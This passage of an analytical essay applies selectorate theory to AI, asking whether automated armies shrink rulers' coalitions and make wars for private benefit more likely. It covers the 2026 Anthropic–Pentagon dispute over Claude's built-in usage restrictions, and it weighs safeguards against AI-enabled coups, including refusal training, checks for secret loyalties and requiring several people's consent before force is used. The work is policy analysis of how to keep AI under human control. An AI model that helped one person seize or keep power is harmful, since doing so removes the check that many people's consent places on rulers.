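Even if the objection is right, the coalition would still be small. A leader who replaces 500,000 soldiers with machines and 500 indispensable engineers has far fewer people to satisfy. She can afford to make 500 people rich, so according to the theory she would pay them in private goods. Needing the engineers makes it less likely that one person could rule entirely alone, but it gives the rest of the population little protection.

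Individual developers may not be indispensable either. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven system grew. Google let its contract expire, and the Pentagon continued with other companies. By October 2026, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using Google's models, among others.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

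A larger test came in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while the American military was relying on its Claude models, which were part of Maven and ran on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company's contract barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes." It responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded the company from military contracts.

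Anthropic's refusal had a practical effect because the company had also built restrictions into the software. For a time, a private company could limit what the armed forces did with one of their main tools. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

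The Pentagon then replaced the tool. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and commanders were calling small AI companies by April. In September, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months before. The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. It had planned to finish in August but needed longer because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report that cites the BBC.

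Sankar said that replacing Anthropic had no operational impact, and Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Both men had reason to present the change as a success, but the Pentagon did replace Anthropic in well under a year. During that time, Anthropic could delay some uses of AI. It was a useful supplier, but it was never a member of the president's winning coalition because it could not threaten anyone's hold on office.

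Michael concluded that the Pentagon should not have relied on one model, and it now uses several. This gives the Pentagon the same advantage over suppliers that a large selectorate gives a leader over her supporters. When five companies can do a job and the government needs only one, each knows that another will replace it if it refuses.

Refusing can also cost a company far more than the contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames the designation for billions of dollars in lost business. The court dispute is largely about whether the government may impose such costs. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred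 military contractors from doing any business with it. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not to punish it for its views on AI regulation. They accepted the argument that overly restricted AI could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. They also said that the president and the secretary of war should decide how to balance the risks.

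Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A company that refuses the government's terms already risks losing the government as a customer. If the September ruling stands rather than Lin's view, the company also risks an official label that can drive other customers away, and fewer companies will refuse.

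The case is a limited test of the objection. Several companies had models good enough to replace Claude, whereas a company far ahead of its rivals could have held out much longer. The Pentagon was also asking for lawful uses, not for help keeping a defeated president in office, which more people inside the companies and the government might refuse to give. But the dispute shows that a government with several good suppliers can replace one that refuses.

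### Keeping many people's consent necessary

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts check them for secret loyalties. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they think no one person could remove others, such as terms of service enforced by the software itself.

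The Anthropic dispute casts doubt on that example. The government could stop using Claude even though it could not remove the model's restrictions. One company's restrictions will bind a leader only if its competitors adopt them too. A law imposing them on every supplier would prevent her from switching to a less restrictive one, and it would spare companies from having to choose between their principles and their contracts. The September ruling suggests that judges may leave decisions about such restrictions to the executive unless Congress has already legislated.

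Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a secret loyalty in one company's product, but it can make an unlawful order easier to carry out. Suppose a leader has five suppliers, and each one's systems have an even chance of refusing such an order. If any one supplier could provide enough force, she has a 97 percent chance of finding one whose systems will comply. Her chance falls to 50 percent if she needs three, and to 3 percent if she needs all five. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects citizens only if the government divides the work so that no single supplier's machines can provide enough force.

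The calculation assumes that the suppliers' decisions are independent. Five systems that learned from similar data, or five companies that all fear losing their contracts, may well make the same choice. Human soldiers' decisions aren't independent either, but an army of 500,000 contains many people with different consciences and friends.

The law can also require several people to approve an order, but their approval is a check only if the leader can't choose them all. American nuclear forces follow a two-person rule, so no one can launch a weapon alone. The rule doesn't restrain the president, who has sole authority to order a launch, because the crew's job is to confirm that the order is genuine. A rule requiring two ministers to approve the use of armed machines would be equally weak if the president could dismiss both. Germany's rule is stronger because its parliament generally has to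 approve armed missions abroad, and the chancellor can't dismiss its members.

A machine that waits for consent may fail in battle, as the judges in Washington feared. A government could reduce this risk by setting different rules for different places. Machines could respond quickly to one commander at the front, but use force in the country's own cities only with the approval of parliament or a court. This would suit a country that fights its wars overseas much better than Ukraine, which has to shoot down drones over its own capital every week and could not ask a court each time. Even there, machines could be allowed to attack incoming drones without approval but required to get it before acting against people.

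Governments could also keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, such as guarding parliament, making arrests and counting votes. These people would cost more than machines, and the armed ones could stage a coup. But they would have to persuade many others to join them, whereas someone who controlled the machines could act alone.

A leader who already has an obedient automated army can ignore all these rules, so legislators have to pass them while she still needs people. In an ordinary democracy, most members of the winning coalition would lose if it shrank, which gives them a reason to insist on such rules. Army officers have an even more immediate reason, because their jobs are among those the machines would take.

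## Whether AI makes wars for private benefit more common

The argument that AI will make private-benefit wars more common has four premises:

1. AI replaces many of the workers, soldiers and officials on whom leaders now depend.
2. Leaders who depend on fewer people need fewer supporters to stay in office, so W shrinks.
3. Leaders who need fewer supporters fight more wars for private benefit.
4. AI does not offset this by changing war in some other way, such as making peace easier to agree on.

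Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put a 24 percent chance on all four being true. AI has begun to replace soldiers and officials, but no coalition has clearly shrunk because of it yet. The claim that small coalitions fight more for private benefit follows from selectorate theory, but nobody has tested it directly, because data on wars don't record who expected to gain.

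### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Gartzke comes closest. He argues that automation threatens democracy, and also that robots could make occupation cheap enough to start a second colonial era, in which advanced states plunder places with weaker armies. He also describes governments that share their takings with a winning coalition and repress everyone else. But in his account, states return to conquest because robots make it cheap, not because democracy declines, and cheap conquest could tempt a government with any number of supporters.

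Other writers defend parts of the argument. Forethought and von Knebel argue that AI can free rulers from their dependence on people, but they write about domestic power. In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) argues that robots move the source of a state's power from citizens to the companies that build the machines, and that this shift weakens popular limits on the use of force. He doesn't ask who would profit from the resulting wars.

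Roff (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, urged people to consider what autonomous weapons could do at home as well as abroad. A reader replied that these weapons could shrink the loyal forces a regime needs to survive. The reader compared these forces to Bueno de Mesquita's "selectorate", although "winning coalition" would have been the better term. The reader was discussing how regimes survive, not which wars they fight. The claim that a smaller coalition leads to more wars for private benefit is therefore an inference from selectorate theory that none of these writers draws.

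### A smaller coalition and a cheaper war

AI could also reduce what a coalition loses in a war without changing the coalition's size. People often confuse this with a shrinking coalition because either can lead to the same war.

Suppose a country of 20 million people could seize a mine worth $12 billion, and its leader would divide the money among her supporters. The campaign would cost $10 billion that the supporters would otherwise have received. Soldiers' deaths and injuries would also cause harm that residents value at $8 billion, spread evenly across the population. If robots did most of the fighting, this harm would be only $2 billion.

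| Winning coalition | Supporters' gain if soldiers fight | Supporters' gain if robots fight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 1,000 people | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |

The large coalition contains half the population, so it bears half the harm. It rejects the war if soldiers fight and accepts it if robots do. The small coalition accepts the war either way because almost none of the dead would be its members or their children.

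A large-coalition leader could therefore start fighting for private benefit because her coalition shrank or because robots replaced her soldiers. But robots that only save soldiers' lives would not make a small-coalition leader more aggressive, since she already ignores those deaths. She would gain from robots only if they made the campaign cheaper or more likely to succeed. Evidence that voters accept wars with fewer casualties supports the argument that leaders are more willing to fight when fewer of their soldiers would die, but it isn't evidence that small coalitions fight more.

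Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons let leaders wage offensive war while losing fewer lives and therefore less political support. They expect less opposition at home to attacks on weak countries, and more small clashes between strong countries, which could escalate. Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if autonomous weapons halved the deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

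Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that a middle-income voter will support more aggressive policies if machines do much of the fighting and richer people pay most of the bill. For example, if a war is worth $100 to each citizen and costs $150 per person, a middle-income voter who pays only $60 in tax towards it gains $40, even though the country loses overall.

Caverley finds a similar pattern in France's war in Algeria. Between the end of 1955 and 1957, French troop numbers there grew two and a half times, while spending on the war grew about eightfold. Exemptions kept much of the middle class out of the army, and professional soldiers and Algerian recruits did most of the dangerous work. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it the most important for themselves and their families.

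AI could strengthen this effect. If most income went to a few owners of AI companies and the government managed to tax them, the middle voter would pay even less for a war. But a reviewer in a roundtable on Caverley's book, published by the security studies forum ISSF, points out that the theory applies only to democracies and does not overturn the democratic peace. The wars it predicts are also not necessarily fought for private benefit. A campaign against terrorists still aims mainly at a public good, even if voters support it because someone else is paying.

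Small-coalition states may get these weapons too. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers rather than assist them, although it lags behind the United States, Israel and China. Russia's leaders already answer to few people, so robots could affect their choices about war without shrinking W.

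### What the public thinks of wars without soldiers

Replacing soldiers with machines makes war somewhat more popular. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) described military operations to Americans and varied whether drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops would carry them out. Support was generally highest for drones and lowest for ground troops. This choice affected support about as much as the chance of success or the likelihood of civilian deaths did. Walsh and Schulzke judged the effect too small to greatly change how often the United States goes to war.

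Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether drones create a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others bear the consequences. If so, people should be more willing to use drones than troops even when a peaceful alternative is available. The researchers found no such effect. The availability of peaceful options affected support for the three kinds of attack in about the same way.

Precise weapons also made people less tolerant of civilian deaths. Respondents who read that a weapon was accurate expressed more regret over the same civilian harm than those who read about a less accurate one. They worried less about civilians when the aircraft carried a pilot, even though the enemy could not shoot it down. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* reports a study in which civilian harm was the strongest reason for opposing a strike, and people would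 often accept a much lower chance of success to reduce casualties.

Concern for foreign civilians could offset some of the political benefit of saving soldiers. In the mine example, the ten million supporters gain $1 billion from the robot war, or $100 each. They would oppose the war if preventing the civilian deaths were worth more than $100 to each of them. Members of a junta of 1,000 would gain $2 million each, so they would have to care far more about those deaths to oppose it.

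These experiments may exaggerate support for using force. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) points out that most such studies question only Americans and often describe attacks on terrorists. Fewer people would probably support attacking a mine in a neighbouring country. Russians may also respond differently from Americans. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical intervention. Moral arguments affected their support most.

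A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers more countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In January 2026, 1,000 people in each of the nine countries rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

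The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Support for military AI rose by 0.45 points with each extra point on the scale of AI's perceived benefits to society, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rival countries to use it anyway. Moral opposition to machines that kill on their own reduced support for the autonomous system, but it had almost no effect on average support for the six uses.

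So the public may do little to stop armies from replacing soldiers. But people can approve of a weapon without approving of a war. A Finn who wants autonomous weapons in case Russia invades may still oppose every war Finland could start. Jungherr and his co-authors didn't ask whether people would support a war if robots fought it, so their survey can't show that AI would make wars for private benefit more popular.

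The spread of drones also doesn't show whether AI makes wars for private benefit more common. Vision of Humanity counts more than 42,000 drone strikes worldwide in 2025, compared with 364 in 2018, and reports more active conflicts involving states than at any time since the Second World War. But armies at war use whatever weapons work, so drones could become common without causing any of the wars.

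### What AI does to the war effort

Leaders with small coalitions put less effort into wars for security, which should limit what they can achieve. AI could weaken this limit by making effort cheaper. Under the R/W rule, each supporter wants to fight on if victory is worth more to them than their share of the money needed to win. That share rises only if the coalition shrinks by a larger proportion than the cost does.

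In the earlier example, victory is worth $2,000 to each of 10 million supporters, and the effort costs $10 billion, or $1,000 each. Suppose AI cuts the cost to $2 billion. If the coalition falls to 2 million people, each person's share is still $1,000. Supporters prefer to give up only if the coalition falls below one million, a tenth of its original size, because each share then exceeds $2,000.

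Cheaper effort matters more in a war for plunder. Victory gives a coalition of 1,000 security worth only $2 million in total, so the coalition wants to fight only if the plunder is worth roughly as much as the war costs. The plunder had to be worth about $10 billion at the old price but only $2 billion at the new one, so the leader has more targets to choose from.

The price may not fall this far. If the enemy uses the same technology, the leader may have to spend as much as before to win. Suppliers of the technology can also keep part of the saving. According to Severini, the Pentagon and SpaceX haggled during the recent war with Iran over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

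Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model gives a more detailed picture of effort, but it doesn't include AI. The following extension is not theirs. Let a be the number of times more that each dollar of war effort achieves with AI, so that supporters value effort at √(am) instead of √m. The last dollar of effort then adds √a/(2√m) to a supporter's satisfaction. Setting this equal to what the last dollar adds through public or private goods, and making total spending equal R, gives

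m = aR / (a + 1/p + ρ²/W)

If a is 1, this is the original formula. The table uses a budget of 100, with p and ρ both equal to 1. The last column shows how much a government without AI would have to put into the war to get the same result.

| Coalition size (W) | Spending on war without AI | Spending on war if a is 4 | Equivalent spending without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 26.7 | 107 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 267 |
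| 10 | 47.6 | 78.4 | 314 |

Without AI, the government with a coalition of 1 spends four times as much on the war as the one with a coalition of 0.1. AI reduces that ratio to 2.5. Both governments spend more with AI because each dollar achieves more, but the one with the larger coalition was already spending a third of its budget on the war, so it has less room to increase its war spending.

If AI arrives and the coalition shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the leader's spending on the war falls from 33.3 to 26.7 but achieves more than three times as much as before. The coalition would have to shrink to about 0.023 before her spending achieved less than it did without AI. The exact threshold depends on the square roots in the model, but both calculations suggest that a leader who loses most of her coalition could still become more dangerous in war.

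### When the leader's guards are machines

Machine guards could free a leader to fight even if she needs as many supporters as before. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, she fights if her private gain is at least the value of office multiplied by the extra risk of losing it by fighting. That risk depends partly on how hard she is to remove. Machine guards make her harder to remove because they won't join a plot or hesitate to fire. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that they would be difficult to bribe, and bribery is how many plotters win over a ruler's human guards.

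Suppose holding office is worth 100 to the leader, and her supporters would be better off by 1 on average if they kept her than if they deposed her. Ordinary luck has a standard deviation of 1. A war would add luck of the same size and leave each supporter worse off by 1 on average. The table shows what happens as machine guards make it more costly to depose her:

| Added cost of removal | Chance of staying without the war | Chance of staying with the war | Private gain she needs |
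|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 76.0% | 21.7 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 92.1% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 98.3% | 1.7 |

Without machine guards, the leader fights only if the war is worth at least a third as much to her as her office. With the strongest guards, that threshold falls below 2 percent. In every row, the war is equally bad for her supporters and she needs the same number of them.

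Guards can make some leaders more cautious. If this leader began with only an even chance of staying in office in peacetime, she would need a private gain of 26 to start the war. Guards that added 1 to the removal cost would raise that threshold to 34.1, because she would have more to lose. Only stronger guards would bring it below 26.

Weeks found that regimes dominated by one person start more conflicts, which fits this argument. But such rulers differ from party leaders in so many other ways that the finding cannot show what guards alone would do.

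Machine guards might also improve the war effort, because a small-coalition leader could send to the front the loyal units that now protect her at home. But she might keep the best machines at home, especially if she doesn't trust the army.

The wars that guards make possible would not always be for private benefit. A secure leader might fight to spread a religion or avenge an old defeat. A war to enrich herself and her circle is for private benefit, but in the model both kinds of motive count as the same kind of personal gain.

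In the extreme case where guards make it impossible to remove a leader, she can stay in office without her former supporters. The winning coalition, W, has then shrunk because they are no longer part of it, even if they still hold the same titles and vote in the same elections.

### When one country changes and when both do

Whether a leader attacks also depends on what her rival has. Suppose two countries have equal budgets, a large coalition has size 10, a small one has size 0.1, and AI makes effort four times as productive. Each country's chance of winning is its share of the two countries' combined effective effort. As in the earlier example, large-coalition leaders need an 83 percent chance of winning to attack, and small-coalition leaders need 33 percent.

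| First country | Second country | First country's chance of winning | Chance it needs | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large coalition, no AI | Large coalition, no AI | 50% | 83% | No |
| Large coalition, AI | Large coalition, no AI | 87% | 83% | Yes |
| Small coalition, AI | Large coalition, no AI | 69% | 33% | Yes |
| Small coalition, AI | Large coalition, AI | 25% | 33% | No |
| Small coalition, AI | Small coalition, AI | 50% | 33% | Yes |

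If only one country gets AI, its new military advantage leads it to attack whether or not its coalition shrinks. A smaller coalition makes the country put in less effort, but it also makes the leader willing to accept worse odds.

AI makes peace more likely if both countries have it and only one leader's coalition shrinks. Neither country attacks in this case. The leader with the small coalition doesn't attack because the democracy would still try harder to win. The democracy has a 75 percent chance of winning, which is too low for its leader to attack. Without AI, it would have had an 85 percent chance against the same small coalition and would have attacked.

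This peace depends on how productive AI makes the war effort. As effort becomes more productive, both governments put most of their money into it, and the democracy's advantage shrinks. Once AI makes effort about nine times as productive, the small-coalition leader's chance of winning passes 33 percent and she attacks.

If both coalitions shrink, the two countries go to war in a situation where two democracies would not. Each leader has an even chance of winning, which is enough for a leader who expects to stay in power after a defeat. The outcome would be the same without AI weapons, so this case depends most directly on the claim that AI shrinks coalitions.

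RAND's dissertation models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. It recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chance of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, because rivals would then be more likely to believe it would defend the third country. This matches the table, in which AI protects a democracy when both it and its rival have the technology.

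According to a July 2025 RAND study cited in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, big new wars are unlikely and AI's net effect "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". But private-benefit wars might be small attacks on weak neighbours, and many of these could happen without a major war. Gartzke expects automation to increase this kind of intervention.

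### Whether the rival can still buy peace

Even when one side has good odds of winning, the weaker side may avert war by offering a settlement. A small coalition is often cheaper to buy off than a whole country, as in the earlier case in which 100 rulers accepted about $50 million of oil. If AI made coalitions smaller and changed nothing else, rivals could often pay them to keep the peace.

Cheap war makes this harder. Jackson and Morelli show that no payment between countries may prevent war if a leader's political bias is strong enough. In the earlier example, two equally strong countries each lose 5 in a war, and the loser also gives the winner 20. If c is the cost to each side instead of 5, a payment to the biased leader's country fails when her bias is above

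(10 + c) / (10 − c)

When the cost c is 5, the limit is 3. If AI cuts c to 1, the limit falls to about 1.2. A leader who weighs the spoils only slightly more than her country's losses would then refuse anything her rival was willing to pay.

Paying the leader's circle directly can fail for the same reason. The junta in the earlier example, with 40 percent of the spoils and 10 percent of the wealth at risk, needs a larger payment if war is cheaper, because it has less to lose:

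| Who can fight more cheaply | Payment the junta needs | Most the rival will pay | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Only the junta's country | 2.9 | 5 | Yes |
| Both countries | 2.9 | 1 | No |

The rival won't pay 2.9 to avoid a war in which it expects to lose only 1. If only the junta's country has AI, its better odds of winning raise both the payment it needs and the rival's expected loss, so extortion is more likely than war. Bargaining therefore works worst when AI keeps both sides' losses from war low, even though AI on both sides sometimes prevented an attack when the countries could not bargain.

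Gartzke doubts that automated war will keep losses low. If only robots fight, a government whose robots have lost may still refuse to give up anything. The winner then has to hurt the loser in some other way, so Gartzke expects both weak and strong states to attack civilians. Both sides would then expect war to do more harm, which would give them more reason to settle beforehand. The wars that did happen would be much worse.

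AI could also make military strength harder to judge, which would make it harder to agree on terms that avoid war. An inspector can count tanks, but two drones that look identical may run very different software. A rival who underestimates a junta's strength may offer it too little to avoid war.

### What rulers could gain and lose

Robots could make conquered land more profitable. Suppose a province yields $3 billion a year and occupying it with soldiers costs $4 billion, so no one would hold it for profit. If robots can do the job for $1 billion, the conqueror makes $2 billion a year. Gartzke describes governments as choosing whether to make something, buy it or take it, and thinks they will take more as occupation becomes cheaper.

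But AI could also make it cheaper to produce things at home. If a ruler can earn $3 billion from a new data centre that costs less than the war, she has no financial reason to take the province. Conquered people would also be worth less as taxpayers if AI did most of the work. The most attractive targets would be places with resources that AI production needs and a government can't easily make, such as minerals or energy.

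A ruler who grows rich from AI also has more to lose in a war. Suppose the junta's members' share of the country's wealth rises from 10 to 40 percent, while their share of any spoils stays at 40 percent. Their bias falls from 4 to 1, so they weigh the war as the whole country would. They may be especially careful if much of their wealth is in data centres, which are large, expensive and impossible to move away from an attack. If their share of the spoils also doubled, to 80 percent, their bias would be 2, and they would again want wars that were bad for the country.

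Losing office would also be worse for such a ruler. In the machine guard example, the strongest guards cut the extra risk from war from about 34 percentage points to less than 2. The leader's office would have to become about 20 times as valuable to make her as cautious as she was without them. A ruler who controlled all the country's AI income might value office that much, but most leaders probably would not.

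Security at home also makes compromise safer. In the earlier example from Debs and Goemans's model, making a concession was as bad for a dictator as losing ten units of wealth, because it raised his risk of losing office by ten percentage points. If machine guards reduced the added risk to one point, conceding would be only as bad as losing one unit, and he might settle a dispute he would otherwise have fought over. A ruler with reliable guards can therefore survive either a lost war or an unpopular peace. She has most reason to choose war if it would bring her something her rival can't offer, such as an excuse to take more from her own citizens.
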